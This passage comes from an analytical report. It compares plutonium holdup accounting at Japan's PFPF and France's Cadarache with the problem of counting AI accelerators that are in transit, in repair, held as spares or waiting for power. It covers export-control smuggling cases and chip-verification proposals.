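The clean-out had taken two and a half years from the disclosure. Kuperman and colleagues contrast this with the IAEA's one-month goal. The comparison is a little harsh, because that goal is for detecting an abrupt loss, not for settling a known discrepancy. But an alarm that takes years to confirm or dismiss does little to stop a state from turning stolen plutonium into a weapon.

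### What "less than 10 kilograms" could mean

Kuperman and colleagues write that the remainder, which was below 10 kilograms, still exceeded a significant quantity (8 kilograms). They call the outcome a "partial resolution". Lyman's earlier account gives no lower limit.

It matters more whether the remainder was powder still in the machines or plutonium that nobody could locate. PNC could have measured powder in the machines with Super GBAS, the improved detector installed five months earlier. An error of 10 percent on 10 kilograms is 1 kilogram, far too little to hide the loss of a bomb's worth. If nobody could locate the plutonium, a bomb's worth could have been missing.

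Three hypothetical outcomes show how little the announcement settles by itself. Each starts with a shortfall of 69 kilograms and assumes perfect measurements.

| Recovered and weighed | Still in the machines | Missing | MUF without the remaining holdup in the inventory | MUF with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 kg | 9 kg | 0 kg | 9 kg | 0 kg |
| 60 kg | 1 kg | 8 kg | 9 kg | 8 kg |
| 52 kg | 9 kg | 8 kg | 17 kg | 8 kg |

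PNC could have announced "less than 10 kilograms" in any of these cases. In the first two, MUF is 9 kilograms if the operator leaves the remaining holdup out of the inventory, whether or not anything is missing. In the third, both the remaining holdup and the MUF that includes it are below 10 kilograms.

### Whether the recovered powder matched the GBAS reading

The clean-out gave PNC a chance to test GBAS against the powder itself. Let B be the GBAS reading before the work, A the holdup measured afterwards and R the recovered plutonium according to laboratory analysis. If no new powder settles in the meantime, then:

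R = B − A

GBAS measured 69 kilograms before the cleanout and 9 after, so staff should have recovered 60. A laboratory result close to 60 would have confirmed that GBAS was accurate for most of the deposit. If staff had recovered only 52, GBAS would have overstated the plutonium in the machines by 8 kilograms, a possibility that Lyman said the IAEA could not exclude.

The recovered weight also gives a much better estimate of any loss L from the original shortfall S:

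L = S − R − A

If R is 60 kilograms with an error of 1 percent and A is 9 kilograms with an error of 10 percent, the combined uncertainty is about 1.1 kilograms. If the estimated loss were zero, the upper limit on the true loss would be 1.8 kilograms at 95 percent confidence. Assuming the books were exact, the clean-out could therefore have ruled out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb.

Neither Lyman nor Kuperman and colleagues report the weight that PNC recovered, and no other published figure has been found. If Lyman uses MUF in its strict sense, a fall from 69 to less than 10 kilograms means that PNC added at least 59 kilograms of measured plutonium to the inventory. The possible loss would then be less than 10 kilograms, before allowing for measurement error. If he uses the term loosely for the deposit in the machines, the announcement establishes neither figure.

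Lyman is a critic of the plant's safeguards and would have had good reason to report a large mismatch if he had known of one. His silence is weak evidence that PNC recovered roughly what it expected, but it does little to rule out a mismatch of a few kilograms.

Even a published weight would have left measurement errors in the books. By the IAEA's reference value, these are about 3.5 kilograms a year for PFPF. If each year's error were independent, the total over five years and seven months would be about 8.3 kilograms, enough to hide a slow theft of one significant quantity. The true uncertainty was probably smaller, because part of the error comes from the annual inventories and cancels in a running total. The error from measuring deliveries and shipments would have remained even if PNC had recovered all the powder.

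### The gain recorded in 2004

Old holdup appeared in Japan's accounts again eight years later. After a member of parliament, Nobuto Hosaka, asked about the combined decrease of 9 kilograms for fuel fabrication in 2004, JAEA supplied the components, which CNIC published:

| Entry | Change in inventory |
|---|---|
| Difference between senders' and receivers' figures | −0.4 kg |
| Transfer to retained waste | −9.4 kg |
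| Recovery from retained waste | +0.05 kg |
| Radioactive decay | −11.3 kg |
| Material unaccounted for | +11.8 kg |
| Total | −9.25 kg |

Staff found 11.8 kilograms more plutonium than was on the books, so the MUF in the IAEA's formula is minus 11.8 kilograms. JAEA explained that most of it had stuck to equipment in gloveboxes over the years. Instruments had become available to measure it, and the operator added it to the account after discussions with the IAEA.

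If all 11.8 kilograms had settled in earlier years and the operator had left them out of each inventory, they would already have caused shortfalls totaling 11.8 kilograms. The 2004 gain would then cancel those shortfalls in the cumulative MUF.

That correction doesn't show whether plutonium was stolen unless the earlier shortfalls are also known. If they had added up to 19.8 kilograms, a gain of 11.8 kilograms would still leave 8 unexplained. CNIC published the figures for only one year, which is not enough for this check.

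CNIC wrote that the 2004 MUF was less than one significant quantity. This is true of the 1-kilogram loss at the reprocessing plant but not of the fuel fabrication gain, which was nearly one and a half significant quantities. That gain falls below one significant quantity only after subtracting the 9.4 kilograms that went to retained waste, and that transfer is a separate entry.

JAEA gave the same explanation for the transfer. Most of the newly measured plutonium therefore entered and left the inventory in the same year, without leaving the site. Agreement with the IAEA makes this more credible than a write-off by the operator alone. Neither movement is visible in the published total of minus 9 kilograms, which also included 11.3 kilograms of decay, much of it from plutonium in long-term storage. JAEA had recorded that decay only when the material went into production.

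The 2004 gain may not be the remainder from 1996, even though the amounts are similar. The figures are for fuel fabrication as a whole, and the Tokai site had an older MOX plant as well as PFPF. GBAS had been measuring PFPF's gloveboxes since 1990, so a deposit that staff could not measure until about 2004 may have been in the older plant or in equipment that GBAS did not cover. New powder could also have settled at PFPF after 1996.

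If some of the 11.8 kilograms came from PFPF, the operator had left part of its holdup out of the inventory for years. That would support Lyman's description of the 1994 shortfall as MUF, at least for the equipment involved. It would not show how PNC had recorded the deposits that GBAS could measure.

### The plant today

PFPF made fuel for Joyo and Monju until January 2011 and now prepares plutonium for storage. JAEA plans to bring in MOX from facilities it is closing elsewhere on the site and store it at PFPF for the long term. JAEA had to remove the three gloveboxes described by Shinozaki and colleagues to make room for new weighing and mixing equipment, which will handle smaller batches to limit the consequences of an accident.

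Hirooka and colleagues describe how staff press the powder into pellets, sinter them and load them into parts left over from Fugen and Monju fuel assemblies. The pellets only have to fit inside the metal tubes, since no reactor will use them. Staff will instead put some powder into aluminium containers inside airtight steel canisters, after heating it to drive off water and organic material that could produce gas and build up pressure.

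Inspectors can count a finished assembly as an item. But to make assemblies, staff have to put the powder through the dusty stages of fuel production again, where some may stick to the machines.

Progress is slow. CNIC's *State of Separated Plutonium* gives the year-end stocks at JAEA's fuel fabrication facilities:

| End of year | Powder and other unfinished material | Fabricated fuel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
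| 2021 | 3,467 kg | 446 kg | 3,913 kg |
| 2022 | 3,428 kg | 484 kg | 3,912 kg |
| 2023 | 3,358 kg | 550 kg | 3,908 kg |
| 2024 | 3,295 kg | 613 kg | 3,908 kg |

The amount of plutonium in fabricated fuel grew by 63 kilograms in 2024. At that rate, JAEA would need about 52 years to turn the rest into assemblies, although it may store some as powder and could speed up once the new equipment is running.

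### Cadarache, where the deposit exceeded the estimate

At the French MOX plant at Cadarache, the operator's estimate proved wrong only when crews took the equipment apart. WISE, the anti-nuclear group that publishes Nuclear Monitor, reports that the operator had expected 8 kilograms of plutonium in inaccessible parts of some 450 gloveboxes, an average of about 18 grams in each. By October 2009, crews had recovered 22 kilograms, and the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), which held the plant's licence, projected a total of up to 39 kilograms, or about 87 grams per glovebox.

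The Cadarache deposit was therefore very different from PFPF's, where the average glovebox held about 4 kilograms and three held most of the plutonium. At Cadarache, an underestimate of about 70 grams per box was enough to miss some 31 kilograms overall, or just under four significant quantities. Kuperman and colleagues call it almost five, but they are counting the projected total rather than the operator's underestimate.

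They also write that the CEA announced the 22 kilograms two weeks into the clean-up. According to WISE, decommissioning had begun in March 2009, about seven months earlier. The French nuclear safety authority, ASN, established that the CEA had known of the problem since June. Nuclear Engineering International reported the reply of the CEA's head, Bernard Bigot, that his staff had told regulators orally in June and July. They had then agreed to wait for an estimate of the total.

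ASN suspended the dismantling on 14 October 2009, mainly for safety reasons. Too much plutonium in one place can start a chain reaction, and ASN found that the underestimate had significantly reduced the margin against such an accident. ARCEA/GASN, a CEA retirees' group, disagreed about the danger. Its *La gestion du plutonium à l'ATPu de Cadarache* (2009) put the largest deposit in any one glovebox at 1.8 kilograms, compared with the 12 kilograms allowed in a box during operation. The two positions are compatible, because the margin could have shrunk significantly and still been large.

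On 3 November, ASN (2009) allowed work to resume on 22 of the 220 gloveboxes still awaiting dismantling. If crews had recovered the 22 kilograms from the other 230 or so gloveboxes, the same average across all 450 would give about 43 kilograms, close to the CEA's upper estimate. Clean-up and dismantling were complete by March 2017, according to *Areva completes Cadarache MOX decommissioning* (World Nuclear News, 2017). No final weight for the recovered plutonium has come to light, so the 39-kilogram figure is still a projection.

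Before the plant closed, Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards body, had reported an "unacceptable amount" of MUF at Cadarache in 2002. It found high values again in 2003. Lyman writes that the eventual explanation involved poorly defined old material and differences between the operator's and inspectors' measurements. That explanation did not mention holdup, though holdup may have contributed. An extra 31 kilograms over about 40 years averages less than 0.8 kilograms a year, small enough to fall within the ordinary uncertainty of an annual account.

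None of these accounts alleges theft at Cadarache. The operator had a poor estimate of how much plutonium its machines contained, and PFPF's designers had made the same kind of mistake. A large gap between the expected and actual deposit is therefore weak evidence of theft, and finding more plutonium than a poor estimate predicted is equally weak evidence that none was taken. If someone had stolen 10 of 39 kilograms before the plant closed, crews would have found 29 and still reported far more plutonium than anyone expected.

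## Where AI accelerators sit when they are not in service

An accelerator that is out of service may be on a cargo plane, on a repair bench, on a shelf of spares, or in a warehouse until a building with enough electricity is available. It has a serial number, so staff can count it as an item once they find it, but it may not be where the company's records place it.

### Why anyone would count accelerators

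Export control is the main reason to count AI chips today. The United States requires a licence to send advanced accelerators to China and wants to stop chips sold elsewhere from ending up there. In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Buyers with US headquarters are exempt, but exporters have to report sales to them.

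The rule also restricts chips for data centres that provide significant computing to Chinese companies. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Chinese companies use data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand to train AI models. An accelerator can therefore stay in Malaysia and still fall under the new controls.

*In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025) reports that members of both parties in Congress introduced bills in 2025 to make chips trackable after sale, and that the Trump administration backed the idea. Some researchers have also proposed international limits on AI computing, under which countries would declare their accelerators and let inspectors check the figures. Export officials have to trace particular chips, so a mix-up of two serial numbers would matter a great deal to them. It would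 hardly matter to treaty inspectors, who would mainly need a reliable total.

### How many accelerators a pool holds

If accelerators enter a pool and leave it at the same steady rate, a simple rule gives the average number inside:

number in the pool = rate of entry × average stay

If 100 accelerators enter the pool each day and each stays 10 days, the pool always contains the last 10 days' arrivals, or 1,000. This is an example of Little's law from queueing theory. The accelerators can leave in any order and their stays can vary, and the pool will still average 1,000 as long as the average stay is 10 days.

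A few very long stays can raise that average a lot. Suppose 99 out of every 100 accelerators stay 10 days and the other is forgotten for two years. The average stay rises from 10 days to about 17, and the pool grows from 1,000 accelerators to about 1,700. On the day of a count, the forgotten accelerators would make up about 42 percent of the pool.

### In transit

An accelerator enters transit when it leaves a factory or warehouse, usually inside a server or a complete rack. The seller's dispatch record normally lists serial numbers. The carrier's papers give the number of boxes, and the customs declaration gives a description, a value and a destination. Carriers, freight forwarders and warehouses hold the goods along the way and have little reason to open the boxes. The accelerator leaves transit when the buyer's staff unpack it and enter it in their records.

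A seller and a buyer can each follow sensible bookkeeping rules and still miscount a shipment. If the seller removes servers from its stock on dispatch and the buyer adds them on arrival, neither inventory includes them in transit. If the seller keeps them in its stock until delivery is confirmed and the buyer adds them when it pays, both may count them.

If an owner of 1,000,000 accelerators receives 600,000 a year and each spends 14 days in transit, about 23,000 are in transit on an average day. The delivery rate and transit time are assumptions, but the delivery rate is realistic for a very large buyer. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, plans to add 2 million Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028, according to TechRadar's *AWS is preparing to unleash 2 million more Nvidia GPUs*. If AWS spreads the deliveries evenly, it will receive 1 million a year and, with the same transit time, have about 38,000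 in transit on an average day.

The 14-day transit time could easily be too short. In one US criminal case, servers went from the United States to the manufacturer's site in Taiwan and then to a buyer elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Two 14-day trips would double the number in transit to 46,000.

The number in transit on a particular day can also differ substantially from the average, because accelerators travel in large consignments. If consignments of 1,000 leave at random times, an average of 23 are in transit at once, with a standard deviation of about 5. The count could therefore be 18,000 or 28,000 accelerators without anything being wrong.

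### Chips that went astray on the way

Prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan have brought several cases over accelerators that allegedly went to China instead of to the user named in the records. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five US prosecutions. Those prosecutions have so far produced guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence.

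Fortune (2025) reported that US authorities arrested four men in November 2025 over Nvidia chips that allegedly travelled from Alabama through Malaysia and Thailand to China. The next month, officials said they had broken up a ring that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to The Wire China. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the October 2026 arrest of a California company owner over servers worth more than $300 million.

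Adding up these sums would not show how many accelerators reached China, because the $160 million includes attempts, and some attempts fail. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three people over a plan to ship servers through a Thai company. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports Nvidia's statement that the would-be smugglers had not passed its checks and had received no GPUs from it. The rules also change, as they did for the H200s that made up many of the chips in the December case. President Trump announced on the same day that Nvidia could sell that model to China.

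Server counts are more useful. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), summarising a Financial Times report, says prosecutors described a senior Nvidia manager as the "central figure". EconoTimes reports that the indictment alleges 74 of the servers entered China. If each server held eight accelerators, a common number, those 74 held about 590. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, or about 7,300 accelerators on the same assumption.

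Another inquiry concerns chips that did reach the declared country. SpeedMatrix, the Malaysian unit of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, imports servers and AI chips for data centres it rents. Malaysia's trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether any of this equipment later left the country, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026).

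Officials had already visited the data centres. *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026) reported that the ministry described those visits as routine monitoring and denied that they had cleared the company. A visit can confirm that a building contains accelerators, but to show that none are missing, officials would have to compare the number there with the number the company imported and account for any that had moved.

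Megaspeed says it takes export controls seriously and has cooperated with US inspections. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A complete list of serial numbers and locations would be good evidence, but it would be stronger if a government had chosen who did the counting.

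### The repair queue

An accelerator enters the repair queue when staff suspect a fault and take it out of service. They open a repair ticket, and if the unit is under warranty, the manufacturer issues a return number. The owner's technicians, a courier and a repair depot may then hold it in turn. Some units go back into service because nobody can find a fault, and others come back repaired. The manufacturer may also replace the unit with a different one, or the unit may be scrapped.

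Records can easily go wrong when an accelerator is replaced. Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces a defective GPU under warranty, which normally lasts three years, according to BNN Bloomberg. The owner ends up with the same number of accelerators but a new serial number. If the replacement arrives before the owner sends back the faulty unit, the owner briefly has one extra accelerator. If staff forget to delete the old serial number, the records will still list an accelerator that the manufacturer may already have scrapped.

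A count of servers can miss a removed accelerator. If a technician takes one faulty accelerator out of a server that holds eight, the server stays in its rack with its label but now contains seven.

Published failure rates vary widely, partly because they measure different events. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Meta's training of the language model OPT-175B on 992 Nvidia A100 GPUs. Meta restarted the job more than 105 times in about 60 days. Many of those restarts may not have involved removing an accelerator, because software and network faults also stop training jobs, and staff can clear many hardware errors without removing anything. If every restart had meant one removed accelerator, Meta would have been removing about 64 percent of them a year.

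The paper also describes a cluster of 3,000 GPUs that at best averaged 56.6 hours between failures, or about 155 failures a year and 5.2 for every 100 GPUs. This rate is very close to the 5 percent often convenient for rough calculations, but it too measures failures, not removals.

More memory errors on newer chips need not make the repair queue much longer, because memory has errors far less often than other GPU hardware. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that Nvidia's H100 goes less than a third as long between memory errors as the older A100. But Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, analysed two and a half years of errors on Delta, a large AI system with A40, A100 and H100 GPUs, and found that the average time between errors was more than 30 times as long for memory as for the rest of the GPU hardware.

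*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many of the failures requiring repair by the vendor. It does not specify whether the percentage refers to accelerators or whole servers. If it refers to accelerators, their yearly failure rate is 24 to 60 percent. If it refers to servers with eight accelerators each, and each failure involves one faulty accelerator, the yearly failure rate for accelerators is 3 to 7.5 percent.

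Industry sources in China told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, BNN Bloomberg reported. At that rate, a fleet that has been running for years would need 20 to 50 percent of its GPUs repaired annually. Some of the GPUs in China have run around the clock for years, so a newer fleet with official support should need repairs less often.

The table applies each rate to a fleet of 1,000,000 and assumes a unit is out of service for 45 days, including shipping both ways.

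| Basis for the repair rate | Units a year | In the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption of 5% a year | 50,000 | 6,200 |
| 3,000-GPU cluster, if every failure meant a removal | 52,000 | 6,400 |
| IBM's rate, if it refers to servers with one faulty accelerator each | 30,000–75,000 | 3,700–9,200 |
| IBM's rate, if it refers to accelerators | 240,000–600,000 | 30,000–74,000 |
| Chinese industry sources | 200,000–500,000 | 25,000–62,000 |

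Staff may also send away a whole server because of one faulty accelerator, which puts seven working accelerators in the queue with it. The server version of IBM's rate gives the same range, 30,000 to 74,000, as the accelerator version.

### Repairs outside official channels

Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China, so independent firms do the work. BNN Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that there were around a dozen such firms. One repaired up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month, charged the equivalent of $1,400 to $2,800 per GPU, and had a test room with space for 256 servers. Another could repair up to 200 chips a month. The demand for repairs suggests that many owners use restricted products without approved support, which Nvidia called a "nonstarter".

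The two firms mostly repaired H100s. The US had banned sales of that chip to China before it launched, so its presence in a Shenzhen workshop suggests diversion. The A100 is weaker evidence of diversion, because it had been on the market for more than two years before the ban and some units could have entered China legally. Repairing either chip is legal in China.

The repair numbers also roughly indicate how many accelerators were in use. At full capacity, the two firms would repair 8,400 chips a year. If a chip needs repair every two to five years, that many repairs would require 17,000 to 42,000 chips in use. The firms may not have been working at capacity, and some of the chips were A100s or other models, so this range is not an estimate of smuggled H100s. It also leaves out the customers of the other ten or so firms.

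These repairs leave no warranty record with Nvidia. A chip's original buyer may still list it as running in another country, or may have written it off as scrap. The workshops replace broken parts and fix memory and circuit-board faults, so an accelerator that one owner has discarded can return to service with another.

### The spare pool

Spares are working accelerators kept ready to replace failed ones. The pool includes new purchases and repaired units, and a stockroom record should list each unit's serial number and shelf. The owner may hold the spares, or a data-centre operator or server manufacturer may keep them nearby. A manufacturer's spare does not appear on the owner's books until a technician installs it.

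Unlike the repair queue, the spare pool has a size that the owner chooses. An owner that keeps 2 percent of a fleet of 1,000,000 has 20,000 spares. If 50,000 accelerators fail each year and a spare replaces each one, the size rule also gives the average wait on the shelf:

20,000 ÷ 50,000 a year = 0.4 years, or about 146 days

If staff always take the nearest box, the ones at the back could stay for years.

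When an accelerator fails, it goes to the repair queue and a spare from the shelf takes its place in the rack. If the technician forgets to update the records, the spare is still listed as a spare while it is running, and the failed unit is still listed as running while it is on its way to a depot. The recorded total is correct, but both locations are wrong. Someone who counts the stockroom on Monday and the racks on Tuesday could also count the same accelerator twice if a technician installs it in between.

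The 2 percent is an assumption, and published research offers only an indirect check. Cui projected that, to cover GPU failures, large systems would need 5 to 20 percent more capacity than their workload requires. Much of that extra capacity would be complete machines already in racks, not spares on shelves. If GPUs were available 99.9 percent of the time, the extra capacity needed would fall by three quarters, to about 1 to 5 percent.

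A spare pool of 2 percent also fits poorly with the highest failure rates. At 24 percent a year, about 660 accelerators would fail every day, and 20,000 spares would run out after 30 days, while the first repaired units would not come back until day 45. The owner would have to keep more spares, arrange faster replacements or leave some servers short of accelerators.

### Chips waiting for power or buildings

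Some accelerators arrive before there is anywhere to run them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company's biggest problem was power, and that it might have "chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", according to Techzine's *Satya Nadella*. He did not say how many. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) relays a report that Amazon receives billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia racks every month even though some sites are not ready for them. That figure measures deliveries, only some of which go into storage.

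The one large estimate comes from Ed Zitron, a persistent critic of the AI industry, who puts the value of GPUs in warehouses at more than $200 billion in *Where're All The AI Chips?* (2026). BNN Bloomberg reported that a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs cost more than 3 million yuan in China in mid-2025, or about $52,000 per GPU. At that price, $200 billion would buy about 3.8 million GPUs, nearly twice as many as AWS plans to add in two years. That many GPUs in warehouses would be remarkable, and Zitron's figure needs better support before anyone relies on it.

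Even a much smaller backlog would matter. If a tenth of the 600,000 accelerators delivered each year wait 180 days for power, about 30,000 are in storage on an average day, more than are in transit. The owner has received these accelerators and probably paid for them, so the purchase records look complete. But they are switched off, often in rented warehouses, so an auditor has to rely largely on boxes and labels.

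A US case shows how badly such an audit can go wrong, if the allegations are true. In March 2026 the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced an indictment over about $2.5 billion worth of servers that a Southeast Asian company bought from a US manufacturer. According to prosecutors, the records falsely identified the company as the user. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

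In August 2025 the compliance team of the manufacturer, Super Micro, checked the sites where the buyer was supposedly storing its servers and recorded 2,107 of them, EconoTimes reports. Prosecutors allege that the team saw non-working replicas and that the real servers were already in China. Some of the same replicas were allegedly in place for Commerce Department inspectors that December, seven months after the spring shipments.

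One of the three defendants, a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). His plea covered four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods (AsiaOne, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is still at large. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

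### A fleet of one million

With the assumptions used so far, about one accelerator in 20 is out of service on an average day, even before any wait for power:

| Pool | Assumptions | Accelerators | Share of fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| In transit | 600,000 deliveries a year, 14 days each | 23,000 | 2.3% |
| Repair queue | 5% of the fleet a year, 45 days each | 6,200 | 0.6% |
| Spare pool | 2% of the fleet | 20,000 | 2.0% |
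| Total | | 49,000 | 4.9% |
| Waiting for power | A tenth of deliveries, 180 days each | 30,000 | 3.0% |
| Total with storage | | 79,000 | 7.9% |

In the example, an accelerator joins the fleet when it leaves the seller. A faulty unit on a courier's truck belongs to the repair queue, so it is not counted again as in transit. Finished accelerators that manufacturers and distributors have not yet shipped are not included.

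The repair rate is the easiest input to replace with published figures, but those figures vary too widely to narrow the estimate much. Without storage, the total is about 47,000 at the lowest rate in the earlier table and 117,000 at the highest. IBM could remove much of that uncertainty by stating whether its monthly percentage refers to accelerators or servers. Transit time and repair time matter just as much, because doubling either one doubles the corresponding pool.

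Even the smaller totals could hide a large diversion. If the 2,107 servers in the August 2025 audit had been real and held eight accelerators each, they would have contained about 16,900 accelerators. That is 1.7 percent of a fleet of one million, but about a third of the 49,000 that would be out of service anyway. An owner or inspector who knew only that 49,000 accelerators were not running could not tell whether 16,900 of them had gone to another country.

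## How far the comparison holds, and how the pools could be counted

When a count finds fewer accelerators than the books show, the owner has to establish whether the rest are still in the system, as PNC had to do for plutonium in 1994. The answer is easier to fake for accelerators than for plutonium, but it is also easier to check, because each accelerator has a serial number and staff can usually go and look at it.

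| | Plutonium at PFPF | Accelerators out of service |
|---|---|---|
| What a count cannot reach | Powder inside gloveboxes and machines | Units in transit, in repair, in spare pools or waiting for power |
| Why | Powder stuck where staff could not get at it without dismantling | Units sit with carriers, depots and warehouses, and some move during the count |
| How to estimate the amount | Neutron counts through the wall, with an error of 10 to 15 percent | Shipping, repair and stock records, or rate of entry × average stay |
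| Whether it grows | By about 12.5 kg a year until the clean-out | Only if more units enter or they stay longer |
| What a full count costs | A clean-out lasting two and a half years and costing $100 million, including new equipment | Staff time at many sites, and a wait for units on the move |
| Who could exploit the gap | The operator, the state or an insider | The owner, its staff, a buyer, a carrier or a repair firm |

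Several authors have compared AI chips with nuclear material. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium", and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adapts arms-control inspections to data centres. Those comparisons concern nuclear controls in general. The comparison with Tokai's holdup is original to this report, as is the match between each counting rule below and a step taken at Tokai.

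### What carries over

PNC could sincerely believe that all its plutonium was present and still be unable to prove it. An owner whose records list 6,200 accelerators as away for repair can be in the same position. Staff may have sent every one to a depot in good faith, but the owner's records show only that the accelerators left, so proof has to come from the depot.

A pool can also outgrow its allowance. PFPF's designers expected about 25 kilograms of holdup, but by 1994 the plant had nearly three times as much. If repairs start to take 90 days instead of 45, a repair queue doubles even if failures don't rise. But the queue then levels off, whereas PFPF's deposits grew for as long as production continued. A repair queue that keeps growing while failure rates and repair times stay the same is therefore more suspicious than steady growth was at PFPF.

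Both accounts have an entry that could reflect either a legitimate delay or a removal. At PFPF, it was plutonium still in the equipment. For accelerators, it is "in transit" or "in repair" with no date attached. Suppose someone steals 200 accelerators from a shipment and the records still list them as in transit. In a fleet of one million, roughly 23,000 would legitimately be in transit, and large consignments can easily change that number by 5,000. The stolen accelerators would add less than 1 percent, too little to notice in the total, but a list of serial numbers and dispatch dates would reveal the theft within weeks.

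### Where accelerators differ

Under the IAEA's standard for items, an account of accelerators should have no material unaccounted for (MUF), so an owner cannot blame a gap on measurement error. If the books list 1,000,000 accelerators and staff find 999,800, a record is wrong, someone has made a false declaration, or 200 accelerators are missing.

Wrong records will be common in a large fleet, and a first count may well turn up thousands of discrepancies, but staff can settle them one at a time. PNC could not do that with GBAS, because repeating the readings would not have removed an error shared by all the gloveboxes.

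Accelerators do not stick to machinery either. An owner can recall most of them, whereas PNC could not have brought in a chosen gram of powder on request. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that US officials pick serial numbers at random and require the owner to ship those chips to a nearby embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. The deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time.

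Deception, however, is easier with accelerators. Plutonium gives off neutrons whether or not its owner cooperates, but a switched-off accelerator gives off nothing that identifies it. Lost or stolen chips will probably be hard to find, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), because from a distance they look like other computers. Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone could strip the serial number from one chip and fix it to another. Even a genuine label may identify only the board. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines an accelerator as a circuit board that carries the chip, memory and other components, so a workshop could remove the chip and leave the labelled board behind.

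Attestation is a stronger check. A chip that is switched on proves its identity with a secret key built into it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening by serial number and confirming by attestation. But anyone who extracts the key can make another device impersonate the chip, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges existing chips probably insecure against the most capable states. Attestation is weakest in the repair queue, because a broken chip may not switch on and an owner can falsely report a working one as broken.

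Unlike plutonium in a glovebox, which a thief must remove before using, an AI chip can do useful work where it is while the records list it as idle. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draft a treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. They calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100s would need about two years to reach that limit. At the same efficiency, 20,000 H100s listed as spares in one building could reach it in about 14 hours.

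Another difference is that Tokai's operator had recorded the plutonium when it arrived, so the books showed how much should be there. No such opening inventory exists for the world's accelerators. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

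*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a census of existing chips based on the makers' records. Without a census, inspectors can check whether a declared spare is on its shelf, but they have no list for identifying chips an owner has not declared.

### What current proposals cover

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven included a registry of chip locations. Plans for tracking chips differ much more in how they treat chips that are not running.

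Location checks are of little use for those chips. In the method that Avellar and Grunewald describe, a server at a known place sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. The method works only after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so it cannot locate chips on a repair bench or a spare shelf. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that it would also miss a diversion during shipping.

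*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that the authorities would notice if many chips went offline to avoid reporting their locations. This would work if the change were sudden. But about 49,000 accelerators in the hypothetical fleet of one million are out of service on an ordinary day, so officials would need to know which ones were offline for a legitimate reason.

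The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let the Commerce Department choose among several kinds of check. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would add a version of it to the annual defence bill. Exported AI chips would need a "chip security mechanism", which could be a location check, a periodic inventory at the user's approved destination, or a periodic statement from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for. The requirement would not apply to chips inside the United States.

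The wording does not fully cover chips that are out of service. An inventory at the approved destination misses chips that are in transit or at a depot elsewhere. A US company that relies on periodic statements has to certify that it keeps secure control of its chips, including their disposal, but the certification covers repairs only if the company does or directly supervises them, so it would apparently not cover repairs at a manufacturer's depot.

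Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, which would give a company time to move things before inspectors arrive. Rehman claims no legal experience, but Huizenga's text does say "periodic" and does not require surprise inspections.

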